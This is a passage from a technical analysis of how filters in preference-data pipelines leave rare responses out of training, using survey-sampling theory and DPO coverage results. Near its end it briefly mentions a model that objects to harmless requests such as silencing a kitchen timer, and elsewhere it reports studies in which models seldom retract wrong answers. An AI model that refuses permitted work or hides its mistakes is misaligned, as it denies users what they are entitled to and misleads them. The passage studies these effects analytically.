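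These figures also depend on the behaviour being equally probable on every prompt. Jones and colleagues found that elicitation probabilities vary widely between queries, and that many are above zero but below 0.01. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 prompts have a probability of 0.1 and the rest have none. The average is still 0.001 and the behaviour appears for about 34 prompts, but all of them are among those 100, so training would have several examples from one kind of situation and none from any other.

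Temperature changes these odds because sampling at temperature $T$ divides the differences in log-probability between possible next tokens by $T$. If the behaviour depends on a single choice between two openings, a temperature of 0.7 reduces the 40 prompts to about 2, and a temperature of 1.5 raises them to about 390. But a higher temperature also makes every other token in the response less predictable, so more candidates will be incoherent. It also doesn't reliably widen the range of values that a model expresses.

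Top-p sampling can undo the gain from a higher temperature. Even at a temperature of 1.5, the usual opening in this example has a probability of 99 percent. A top-p setting of 0.95 would keep only that opening, so the behaviour would not appear for any of the 10,000 prompts.

Neither setting can add much variety to the responses of a model that has been through alignment training. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Alignment training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. They calculated it after truncating each distribution with top-p at 0.9, so it leaves out the least likely tokens.

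Much of this narrowing happens before preference training begins. In one pipeline that Yang and colleagues examined, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor on story writing from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO then lowered it only slightly, to 2.17. In a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, however, DPO had the larger effect. When fine-tuning causes most of the narrowing, even the candidates for the first round of comparisons come from a narrow distribution.

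Yang and colleagues also tested how much sampling settings matter on science and engineering questions. Moving from a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9 to a temperature of 1 without truncation lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 70B Instruct from 78.5 to 75.9 percent, while the base model's accuracy fell from 78.0 to 63.5 percent. They conclude that these settings barely affect aligned models, but the results are less clear for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose accuracy fell from 63.0 to 50.5 percent. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of how often a model refuses or objects.

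A longer response offers more places for some behaviours to occur. If a model adds a warning with probability 0.001 at each of ten paragraph breaks, about 1 percent of its responses will contain one. Extra paragraphs don't increase the chance of a behaviour that must come first, such as a refusal to begin the task. But models usually become more predictable as a response goes on, which has the opposite effect. When Yang and colleagues replaced part of a model's text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. A limit on response length can also remove anything that usually comes at the end.

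### Four behaviours at measured rates

How rare a behaviour is depends on the prompt. Llama-2-7B-Chat nearly always refuses harmful requests, so its candidate responses to those prompts will seldom include a compliant answer to compare with a refusal. But it might hardly ever refuse a request that only an expert would recognise as dangerous, and then the candidates would seldom include a refusal. A refusal rate averaged over all prompts would hide both gaps.

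Admissions of error are often rare even when the model can recognise the error. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters could recognise as wrong when asked separately. They then had each model continue from its wrong answers. The models took back between 1.5 and 25.8 percent of them, depending on the model and the type of question. Reasoning models, which the study left out, retract statements much more often.

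In some cases the model stopped too early to take back a wrong answer. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B ended its response right after the answer 74 percent of the time. Early stopping cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 7B almost never stopped there and still took back only 11 percent of its wrong answers. Admissions are also rare because a model can only admit the mistakes it makes. If a model answered one question in ten wrongly and took back 1.5 percent of those answers, only 0.15 percent of its responses would contain an admission. A fluent correction would barely affect perplexity, so a cap on perplexity would usually keep the few corrections the model produced.

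Rates for warnings vary even more, partly because researchers define them differently. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* reports some form of disclaimer or referral in 99 percent of answers. An earlier study it cites, which used a narrower definition and older models, found disclaimers in 10.8 to 13.1 percent.

How often models give warnings also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, GPT-4o advised caution in 1.3 percent of its answers under one style of prompt, while Gemini 1.5 did so in 77.3 percent under another. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found health disclaimers in 82.8 percent of answers to written questions but only 28 percent of answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok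 4 Expert gave none with the images, although each answered only five such questions. A developer who checked only written questions could conclude that warnings were common enough to need no special attention.

Annotators can choose between two behaviours only if the candidates include both. The table shows how often four candidates would include both at several of these rates, if the rate were the same on every prompt. The last row is an illustration.

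| Behaviour and setting | Rate | Prompts whose four candidates are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal of a harmful request, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 96.1% | 15% |
| Warning, Gemini 1.5, more favourable prompt | 77.3% | 64% |
| Taking back a wrong answer, highest measured rate | 25.8% | 69% |
| Taking back a wrong answer, lowest measured rate | 1.5% | 6% |
| Warning, GPT-4o, less favourable prompt | 1.3% | 5% |
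| Harmful act | 0.1% | 0.4% |

### Rare behaviours to encourage and rare behaviours to prevent

These filters affect a rare harmful act much as they affect a rare refusal. A perplexity cap may keep the act because it can be fluent, but ordinary sampling will seldom produce it. In a preference pair, however, the harmful act would normally be the rejected response, while a justified refusal should be the chosen one.

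Whether a rare response was chosen or rejected affects which filters remove it. Under Zhang and colleagues' margin rule, the lower limit can discard pairs in which a rare good response was chosen, and the upper limit can discard pairs in which a rare bad response was rejected.

Leaving a rare behaviour at its original rate has different effects depending on whether the behaviour is useful or harmful. If training never raises the probability of a useful warning, the model will keep omitting it in nearly every conversation where it matters. A harmful act that stays at one in a million will be absent from almost every conversation, but a widely used model may have millions of conversations. The chance of seeing such an act at least once is about 4 percent in a dataset of 40,000 candidates and 63 percent over a million conversations.

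Safety training can make harmful examples even harder to collect. Qi and colleagues point out that once a model has learned to open with a refusal, its samples hardly ever begin harmfully. Reinforcement learning on those samples can then almost never penalise what the model would write after a harmful start. They argue that this helps explain why safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens.

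Small tests are much better at revealing a missing good behaviour than a rare bad one. If a developer wants a warning in most answers and finds none in 100, the problem is obvious. Finding no harmful acts in 100 answers is weaker evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

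## When selection biases what is learned and when it does not

A preference dataset can lack most rare responses and still teach correct rewards for the rest. Whether it does depends on how the pipeline chose its comparisons and which responses the dataset is meant to describe. Survey statisticians have terms for both, because they also draw conclusions about a population from the part they can reach.

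### Preference data as a survey

A survey starts from a target population, which Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* defines as the set of units about which someone wants information. The frame is the list or device that gives access to those units, such as a telephone directory for a survey of households. In preference data, the units are responses to prompts, or pairs of responses. The frame is whatever generates the candidate responses, usually the policy with its sampling settings.

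A unit's inclusion probability is its chance of being sampled. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, give the classical requirement that every member of the population should have a known inclusion probability above zero. An objection to silencing the chlorine alarm has a low inclusion probability because the model seldom writes one, and top-p sampling can reduce that probability to zero. Using more prompts or candidates can make up for a low inclusion probability, but it can't produce a response whose probability is zero.

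*The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff* distinguishes undercoverage, where a survey excludes a unit from selection, from nonresponse, where the survey selects the unit but gets no data. In a preference dataset, an objection that the sampler cannot produce is undercoverage, and a pair that an annotator skips is nonresponse.

Undercoverage can be accidental or deliberate. *Standards and Guidelines for Reporting on Coverage* (Provost, 2003) gives the example of Canadian telephone surveys, which deliberately left out households without a conventional phone. Fewer than 2 percent of households were excluded, but they differed from the rest in income and in how often they moved. Provost advised statisticians to keep checking the size and character of the excluded group, because mobile phones might enlarge it. Similarly, the set of responses that a likelihood filter excludes can change with every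 new version of the model.

### Why leaving out small firms is safer than leaving out rare responses

A likelihood filter is a form of cut-off sampling, in which a survey deliberately gives part of the population no chance of selection. *A Framework for Cut-off Sampling in Business Survey Design* (Benedetti, Bee and Espa, 2010) describes how statistical offices use it, dividing firms into a take-all group of the largest, a take-some group from which they draw a sample, and a take-nothing group of the smallest. Canada's monthly manufacturing survey left out the establishments that made up the bottom 2 percent of shipments in each province.

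Cut-off sampling produces biased estimates, and the bias comes entirely from the excluded units, called the take-nothing group. Statisticians accept this bias when the exclusion reduces the variance of the estimate by more than the square of the bias. They also correct for the excluded units using earlier data. If an earlier census showed that the excluded firms shipped 2 dollars for every 98 shipped by the rest, they add 2 dollars for every 98 in the new total, and the estimate is wrong only to the extent that the proportion has changed. Developers can't make such a correction because they have no census of rewards.

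Haziza, Chauvet and Deville (2008), in *A Note on Sampling and Estimation in the Presence of Cut-Off Sampling*, warn that uncorrected estimates can be strongly biased if the excluded units differ from the rest. Excluding small manufacturers is fairly safe because they have small values of the quantity the survey measures. Excluding rare responses is less safe because a response with low probability may have the highest reward.

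Groves and Couper give a formula for the error in an average when some units are missing:

$$\text{bias} = \text{share missing} \times (\text{average of those present} - \text{average of those missing})$$

In their example, respondents spent an average of \$201 on clothing in a quarter and nonrespondents spent \$501. The survey understates average spending by \$15 when 5 percent of people don't respond, and by \$120 when 40 percent don't.

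An exclusion that hardly affects a description of the current model can still determine how the trained model behaves. In the alarm example, leaving out the objections understates the current policy's average reward by only 0.02 points. But training depends on the two-point difference in reward between objections and scripts, which is large enough at $\beta = 0.25$ to make objections the usual response.

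### Ignorable selection and hidden causes

Preference learning estimates how labels depend on responses, and this estimate can remain accurate under selection that would bias an average. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to go missing. The central condition is that the data are missing at random, which means that, given the observed data, the chance of a value being missing does not depend on the value itself. That chance can still depend on the observed data.

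When a perplexity filter drops a pair before labelling, the pair's label is missing. Perplexity depends only on the prompt and the response, both of which the developer can record, so the label is missing at random. Selection would depend on the label itself if annotators tended to skip pairs when they were about to choose the objection, perhaps because their instructions put helpfulness first.

For methods based on the likelihood function, such as fitting a Bradley-Terry model, Rubin also requires the parameters of the missing-data process to be distinct from the parameters under study. A filter that uses a frozen reference policy and a fixed threshold has no unknown parameters, so it meets this condition too, and the selection is therefore ignorable.

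The sample may still differ greatly from the population. Groves and Couper describe a survey that reaches some education and race groups less often than others, although within each group respondents and nonrespondents have the same employment rate. The survey's raw employment rate is wrong for the whole population even though its rate for each group is right. Likewise, a filtered dataset may misstate how often cautious responses win overall while giving the right probability that people prefer one particular response to another.

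Selection is not ignorable if something unrecorded affects both selection and the outcome. Heckman (2013), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, a republication of his article from 1979, treats the resulting bias as the effect of an omitted variable. Suppose an outcome is $h = a^\top f + u$, where $f$ contains recorded features and $u$ is everything unrecorded. A unit enters the sample only if $b^\top g + v > 0$, where $g$ contains recorded causes of selection and $v$ the unrecorded ones. If $u$ and $v$ are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and $v$ has a variance of one, the average outcome among selected units is

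$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid f, g, \text{selected}] = a^\top f + \rho\, s\, \lambda(b^\top g)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of $u$, and $\lambda$ is the standard normal density divided by the cumulative probability at the same point. The last term is zero if the unrecorded causes are uncorrelated. Otherwise, if the regression omits this term, the coefficients on the recorded features will usually include part of the selection effect. Heckman's remedy is to estimate the selection rule first, then add the estimated $\lambda$ to the regression as another variable.

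Voluntary feedback can bias what is learned when something unrecorded affects both who responds and what they prefer. For example, when a chat product asks users to pick between two answers, irritated users may respond more often and also prefer blunter answers, and the recorded text may not reveal their irritation. Selection by a likelihood filter has no such hidden cause, because the developer wrote the rule and can calculate its result for any pair.

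### The case that a likelihood filter is harmless

These ideas lead to a defence of likelihood filters with four premises:

1. The filter uses only the prompt and the two responses, never the label.
2. For every kept pair, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other is therefore the same as it would have been without the filter.
3. One reward function explains all the labels, and the model in training can represent it.
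4. The kept pairs connect all the responses of interest, either directly or through other responses.

If all four hold, training with enough labels recovers the correct differences in reward. Let $K = 1$ mean that the filter keeps a pair. Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, y_1, y_2, K = 1) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, y_1, y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The first equality expresses premises 1 and 2, and the second expresses premise 3. Each kept pair then gives one difference in reward, since the log-odds of preferring $y_1$ equal $r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$.

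Premise 4 allows these differences to add up. Suppose annotators prefer a script with comments over a bare script 73 percent of the time, a difference of one point, and prefer an objection over the script with comments equally often. The objection is then two points above the bare script, even if the filter removed every direct comparison between them. The filter only makes this estimate less precise, because the dataset has fewer labels and the errors in each step accumulate.

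### McFadden's result on choosing a home

Economists use a theorem of the same form. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978), wanted to estimate what households value in a home when each could choose among far too many dwellings for a computer of the time to handle. He assumed a multinomial logit model, in which the probability of choosing home $i$ from the full set $C$ is

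$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{V_j}}$$

where $V_i$ is the part of the home's value that depends on observed attributes, such as price and distance to work. With only two homes, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The odds between any two homes do not depend on which others are available.

McFadden proved that a researcher can estimate the model from a smaller set of homes, $D$, leaving out households whose actual choice is not in it. Let $q(D \mid i)$ be the probability that the researcher uses set $D$ for a household that chose home $i$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $i$ was the choice, given $D$, is

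$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{e^{V_i}\, q(D \mid i)}{\sum_{j \in D} e^{V_j}\, q(D \mid j)}$$

If $q(D \mid j)$ is the same for every home in $D$, it cancels, and the ordinary model applies to the smaller set. McFadden calls this the uniform conditioning property. One of his examples is a fixed subset that the researcher picks without regard to the households' choices. A likelihood filter with a fixed threshold selects responses in the same way. For a pair of responses, uniform conditioning is premise 1, that the chance of keeping the pair does not depend on which response was preferred.

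Estimation can also succeed when the chances differ, provided that none of them is zero and the researcher corrects for them. Suppose the researcher divides homes into neighbourhoods and compares each household's choice with one random home from every other neighbourhood. Then $q(D \mid i)$ is proportional to the number of homes in the chosen home's neighbourhood. Without a correction, a home in a neighbourhood ten times as large would seem 2.3 points more attractive than it is, because $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. Adding $\log q(D \mid j)$ to each home's value in the likelihood removes the error.

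### Filters that depend on the label

Some likelihood filters, such as Zhang and colleagues' margin rule, break premise 1. The margin changes sign if the other response wins, and the rule's two limits are not equally far from zero. Suppose one response in a pair has a log-probability 0.19 higher than the other. If the more probable response won, the margin is 0.19 and the rule keeps the pair. If it lost, the margin is −0.19, just below the lower limit, and the rule removes the pair.

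Zhang and colleagues built their pairs in a way that fixed the labels, and the affected range is narrow. With human labels and only a lower limit, the bias could be severe. Suppose annotators prefer the objection to the alarm script 88 percent of the time, but the objection is far less probable under the policy. The filter would discard the 88 percent of labels that favor the objection and keep the 12 percent that favor the script, so the model would learn that people prefer the script. Adding an upper limit of the same size would restore premise 1, because the filter would then depend only on the size of the likelihood gap.

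A filter can also depend on the labels indirectly. Suppose a team trains a model on some pairs, then filters those same pairs by the new model's probabilities for another round of training. The first round made each rejected response less probable relative to the chosen one. A rare response near the threshold is therefore more likely to fall below it if it lost its comparison than if it won, so rare responses will win more often in the kept pairs than in the original ones. To avoid this, the team can calculate the probabilities with a model that has never trained on those labels.

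Agreement filters depend on labels by design. Kutalev and Markoff, for example, kept an on-policy pair only if all three assessors chose the same response. If each annotator independently prefers response A with probability $p$, the share of unanimous pairs in which A wins is

$$\frac{p^3}{p^3 + (1-p)^3}$$

A unanimity filter with three annotators cubes the odds that one response is preferred to another, so the log-odds triple. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this multiplies every difference in reward by three. It preserves the order of the responses but has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by three. In the alarm example with $\beta = 1$, the trained model would object 80 percent of the time instead of 7 percent.

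Judgements are not fully independent in practice, so the factor will not be exactly three. An agreement filter can be useful if most disagreements come from inattention, but disagreement can also reflect different values. Suppose 80 percent of a large pool of annotators consistently prefer one response and 20 percent prefer the other. If the developer draws three annotators at random for each pair and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, the minority's choice will win in about 1.5 percent of the kept pairs.

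Reward-gap filters can also break premise 1. If a judge model's scores vary from run to run, and the same run is used both to label pairs and to select those with a wide enough gap, the kept pairs will be those in which chance exaggerated the difference. Using the judge's scores only to select pairs, and having people label them, avoids this problem.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured a related effect in tests of AI reasoning. They edited a step in a model's written reasoning and checked whether its answer changed as it should. Some evaluators run such tests only on questions that the model first answered correctly. On 1,000 arithmetic tasks, this restriction raised the success rate of the model GLM-5.3 by 7.4 percentage points. If $A$ is 1 for a success and $C$ is 1 for a correct first answer, the gap is exactly

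$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[AC]}{\mathbb{E}[C]} - \mathbb{E}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

Pan and Pan attribute 42.8 percent of the gap to differences between tasks with different numbers of editable operations. The rest arises among tasks with the same number.

The identity also applies to preference data, with $A$ equal to 1 if the annotator prefers the more cautious response and $C$ equal to 1 if the filter keeps the pair. A filter that satisfies premise 1 makes the same decision about a given pair whatever its label, so any gap comes from differences between pairs. An agreement filter adds a second part to the gap, which arises among repeated judgements of the same pair, and this part distorts the rewards. A developer could measure both parts by labelling a random sample of pairs before filtering.

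### Where the other premises fail

Premise 2 can fail even when the filter ignores labels, because annotators may not judge each pair in isolation. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers, for example, ranked several responses at once. If a filter removes the only objection from the list, the labelers may never think of the alarm as a safety matter and could rank the remaining scripts differently.

The argument also depends on the labels reflecting what people prefer. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of pairs and the bias of an AI judge as separate problems. AI judges can favour long answers, answers in the first position or answers from models similar to themselves, and no rule for selecting pairs removes the need to correct for this. The proposed correction uses a smaller set of pairs with both human and AI labels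 to estimate how much the training loss changes when the AI's labels replace the human ones, then subtracts that amount.

If premise 3 fails, no single reward function fits every comparison, and training produces a compromise that depends on which pairs the filter kept. Guevara and Ben-Akiva point out that McFadden's assumptions are easily violated when there are many alternatives, since neighbouring homes share qualities the researcher has not recorded. Two scripts that differ by one line share unrecorded qualities in the same way. If premise 4 fails, the labels contain no information about how one group of responses compares with another, much as a sample of homes without gardens cannot show what households would pay for a garden.

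### Choosing the target population

If all four premises hold, the learned rewards are right for every population made up of the connected responses. If premise 3 or 4 fails, or if the developer wants an average, the size of the error depends on the target population, so whether a dataset is biased depends on what it is meant to describe.

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, cite a sepsis detection model trained on data from three healthcare systems. Critics later faulted its performance in hospitals across the United States. The same data might have represented patients in those three systems well.

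Choosing a convenient target population can eliminate undercoverage by definition. The US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology lists "defining target population to equal frame population" among the strategies for minimising coverage error. This is honest if users of the data know about it. But if a developer defines the target as whatever passes the filter, the responses the filter removes no longer count as missing, even though the dataset still lacks them.

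The table lists three more serious candidates and shows how much of each would be missing in the alarm example if a filter removed every objection.

| Target population | What sets the frequencies | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| Current outputs | The reference policy | 1% |
| Deployment outputs | The policy after training on unfiltered data, with $\beta = 0.25$ | 97% |
| All responses people care about | A decision, here to count both behaviours equally | 50% |

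Current outputs are the easiest target to sample, and they suit a developer who wants to describe the existing model or make small changes to its style. But when the goal is to teach values, they give the least weight to the behaviours that training is meant to make more common.

Deployment outputs are closer to what users will experience, but nobody can sample them before training. They also depend on the prompts that users write, which may differ from those in the dataset. Checking the dataset against the finished model's outputs can also give false reassurance. If the filter removed all objections and training left their probability at 1 percent, the deployed model would object 1 percent of the time, and the dataset would appear to have missed only 1 percent of deployment outputs. The table gives 97 percent because it is more useful to compare with the model that complete data would have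 produced.

The broadest target includes responses that no current model gives. It resembles what Provost calls an ideal population, which statisticians must replace with one they can define and delimit before running a survey. For example, Provost narrows the children who pass through Canada's elementary schools to all elementary students in a given year. A developer could similarly define the target for preference data by listing behaviours, such as refusing, warning and admitting an error, and the kinds of prompt on which each matters.

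The list would still need frequencies, which sampling cannot supply. So somebody has to decide how much weight to give one justified objection to silencing a chlorine alarm relative to ninety-nine competent scripts.

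## Behaviours that never appear in a comparison

If an objection to silencing the chlorine alarm appears in one pair out of 5,000, collecting a hundred times as many pairs makes the estimate of the objection's reward about ten times as precise. But more pairs from the same pipeline don't improve that estimate if a filter removes every objection.

### Two rewards that fit the same labels

Let $B$ be a behaviour that the filter always removes, such as objecting, and let $r_1$ be a reward function that scores every objection two points above every script. A second function gives the scripts the same scores but puts objections two points below them:

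$$r_2(x, y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x, y) - 4 & \text{if } y \in B \\ r_1(x, y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and neither response is ever in $B$. The two functions therefore have the same loss on any dataset the pipeline can produce, including held-out pairs a developer might use for checking. But with $\beta = 0.25$ and a reference policy that objects 1 percent of the time, training on $r_1$ produces a model that objects 97 percent of the time, while training on $r_2$ produces one that objects about three times in a million.

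The problem also arises if objections are compared only with each other. The labels then rank the objections among themselves, but adding the same constant to all their scores changes no label's probability.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for multi-step decisions. Even unlimited comparisons between complete sequences of steps place no constraint on the reward of an unreachable step. This is harmless if the policy will act in the same environment, because it can never take that step either.

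A likelihood filter can keep a response out of the dataset, but the trained model can still write it. The closer parallel is a reward learned in one environment and used in another. Skalse and colleagues note that nothing can guarantee the result if the two environments have very different reachable states. The learned reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others.

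### What determines the excluded behaviour's probability

A reward model's score for a behaviour that never appears in a comparison depends partly on generalisation from similar text. Suppose reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and one feature measures caution. A bare script has a caution of 0, a script with a short warning has 0.5, and an objection has 1. If the filter removes the objection but annotators prefer the script with the warning to the bare script by one point, the model will score the objection one point higher still. If every kept script is equally cautious, the labels contain no information about the weight on caution. This extrapolation can also be wrong, since people may like a short warning but dislike a response that withholds the script.

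This example adapts one from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024). Their version gives the unseen response the lowest reward, apparently by mistake, since the text calls it the best. They also ran a simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. The 10,000 labelled pairs covered only 50 responses, and the best one was not among them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model raised the probability of the best response, while the preferred responses in the data became less probable.

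After the shared features were removed, a label on one response carried no information about any other. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen responses, even though their rewards could be arbitrarily bad.

The reference policy also matters, because training multiplies the probability that policy gives each response by a factor that depends on the reward. But a neutral score doesn't necessarily preserve a behaviour. Suppose the reward model gives half the scripts a reward of 1, the other half −1, and the unseen objection 0. With $\beta = 0.25$, objections fall from 1 percent of responses to about 0.04 percent, because the scripts with a reward of 1 gain so much probability.

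A third influence is the displacement of probability by DPO, described earlier. Halving the probability of every script and moving the other half to objections leaves the ratios in the DPO loss, and therefore the loss, unchanged. So the labels are compatible with any share of objections below 100 percent, and the share a policy ends up with depends on the network and how it is optimised.

*Rethinking DPO* demonstrates displacement in a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each. The data omitted two responses per prompt, and DPO raised the probability of some of these omitted responses. When a language model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained for 100 passes over 1 percent of UltraFeedback, the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell steadily. Training for so many passes on so little data probably exaggerates the effect.

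The paper's remedy, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can fall when a rejected response becomes less probable. In the single-pair case that the proof covers, the recommended setting keeps the chosen response at no less than half its reference probability, provided the loss falls at every step. This limits displacement but adds no information about responses that never appear in a comparison.

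### Even odds for a rare behaviour

The optimal-policy formula also shows how large a reward advantage a rare behaviour needs to become common. Suppose the behaviour has reference probability $p$ and the same advantage $\Delta$ over every alternative. Its odds grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so it reaches even odds when

$$\Delta = \beta \log\frac{1 - p}{p}$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the required advantage is about 0.92. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means that annotators prefer the behaviour in 71.5 percent of comparisons. A response that the model initially gives once in 10,000 attempts can therefore become as common as all the others combined, even when annotators are far from unanimous in preferring it.

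*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for $\beta$ in standard implementations. The table shows how often annotators would have to prefer a behaviour for it to reach even odds.

| Reference probability | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 51.1% | 61.3% | 90.9% |
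| 1 in 10,000 | 52.3% | 71.5% | 99.0% |
| 1 in a million | 53.4% | 79.9% | 99.9% |

But the formula uses the learned reward, so training must first estimate the advantage from comparisons. If a pipeline samples two responses per prompt, a behaviour with probability 0.0001 appears in about one pair in 5,000. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would contain about 20 such pairs. An advantage estimated from them would have a standard error of about half a point.

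That error has a large effect when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, an estimate half a point too low leaves the behaviour at 0.7 percent instead of 50 percent, and an estimate half a point too high takes it to 99.3 percent. With ten million pairs, the standard error falls to 0.05 points and the range narrows to 38 to 62 percent. If the inclusion probability is zero, no number of pairs can produce an estimate.

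### Why DPO needs wider coverage

Song and colleagues study how much of the response space a dataset must cover before training can reach the optimal policy. They assume that the reference policy generates the responses in the dataset. Global coverage means that for some finite number $C_{\text{glo}}$, every possible policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

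A policy could put all its probability on one response, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is one divided by the smallest reference probability of any response. Language models usually meet this condition in principle, but $C_{\text{glo}}$ can be enormous. The typical 200-token response in the earlier example had a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, which makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ greater than $10^{43}$, and top-p sampling makes it infinite.

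Partial coverage requires a bound only for policies close to the reference policy. For every policy whose average Kullback-Leibler divergence from it is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$, the same ratio must stay below a number $C_{\varepsilon}$. This number can't exceed $C_{\text{glo}}$ and may be much smaller.

The proof that DPO needs global coverage uses a small counterexample:

1. There are three possible responses, and the reference policy gives the third a probability of zero.
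2. DPO learns rewards for the other two that are almost right, with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$.
3. That error allows both rewards to be too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which lowers both responses' probabilities. If $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, they keep only 90.5 percent of their optimal probability.
4. The remaining 9.5 percent goes to the third response. Its reference probability is zero, so the divergence from the reference policy is infinite, and the objective that training was meant to maximise is minus infinity.

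A model can therefore have a tiny error on the covered responses and still give substantial probability to an uncovered one. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

Online reinforcement learning avoids the counterexample in two ways. Its reward model has scores bounded between $-R'$ and $R'$, so it can't give the third response an infinite reward. Online reinforcement learning also calculates the drift penalty on fresh samples from the current policy, so a response that becomes more probable during training counts towards the penalty even if it is missing from the dataset. DPO applies its penalty only to responses in the dataset.

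The best policy under the learned reward must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, which has no drift to pay for. Its average score can be at most $2R'$ higher, so

$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] \le 2R'$$

Dividing by $\beta$ gives the distance within which partial coverage must hold. If it does, the shortfall is at most proportional to $C_{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the reward model's average squared error. This guarantee can still be weak because, as Song and colleagues point out, even a policy with a modest divergence can have an exponentially large probability ratio on some responses.

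The HyPO algorithm adds a penalty to DPO for drifting from the reference policy, measured on fresh, unlabelled samples. In summarising Reddit posts, it raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and lowered the model's divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49. The extra samples limit displacement but carry no preference labels, so they add no evidence about which of the missing behaviours people would prefer.

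A likelihood filter also breaks the assumption behind the guarantee for reinforcement learning. The reward model is accurate only on the responses the filter kept, but the drift penalty still uses the full reference policy, which gives objections a probability of 1 percent. The penalty limits how much a wrong score can change the probability of an excluded behaviour, but it can't correct the score. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.25$, an error can multiply a behaviour's odds by at most about 3,000. That could raise the probability of objections from 1 to 97 percent, but it could raise that of a one-in-a-million act only to 0.3 percent.

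### Missing good behaviour and missing harmful behaviour

A rare desirable behaviour needs evidence in its favour, from labels or from generalisation, to become common. At a low $\beta$, even a small true advantage would have been enough, so excluding the behaviour from comparisons can greatly reduce how often the trained model shows it.

The main danger with a rare harmful behaviour is that training will mistakenly make it more likely. Suppose a model performs a harmful act once in a million responses and the reward model wrongly scores it one point above the alternatives. At $\beta = 0.1$, training would raise its probability to about 2.2 percent. An annotator who had seen the act would probably have rejected it, but a filter that removes the act also removes the rejection. Displacement can also raise the act's probability, even if no reward model scores it wrongly.

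Any safeguard that keeps the policy close to its starting point therefore works better for preventing a harmful act than for teaching an objection. A stronger drift penalty helps keep the harmful act rare, but it also raises the advantage an objection needs to become common.

### Principles and demonstrations

Developers can add information that doesn't come from comparisons, such as a written principle that the model should object when an alarm may indicate danger. If a judge model applies the principle to the policy's own samples during reinforcement learning, it can reward an objection even if no annotator ever compared one. The policy still has to produce an objection, which takes about 10,000 samples on average if the probability is 0.0001. If the judge only labels pairs that pass a filter, it never applies the principle to an objection. The judge also has to generalise, and may misapply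 the principle in an unusual case.

Supervised fine-tuning on example objections acts more directly, by raising the probability of objections before preference learning starts. If that probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.05, about 19 percent of prompts would have at least one objection among four candidates, up from 0.04 percent. The preference rate needed for even odds of an objection at $\beta = 0.1$ would also fall from 71.5 to 57.3 percent.

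Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone, provided that each resolves some ambiguity the other can't. But they also found that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities when they come from the same environment.

A demonstration shows that an expert objected to one request, but it doesn't show how much better the objection was than other responses, or which similar requests should get a plain answer. A model trained on too narrow a set of demonstrations could start objecting to harmless requests, such as silencing a kitchen timer. Comparisons on both requests that warrant an objection and requests that don't would help teach the model when to object.

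### Repeated on-policy rounds

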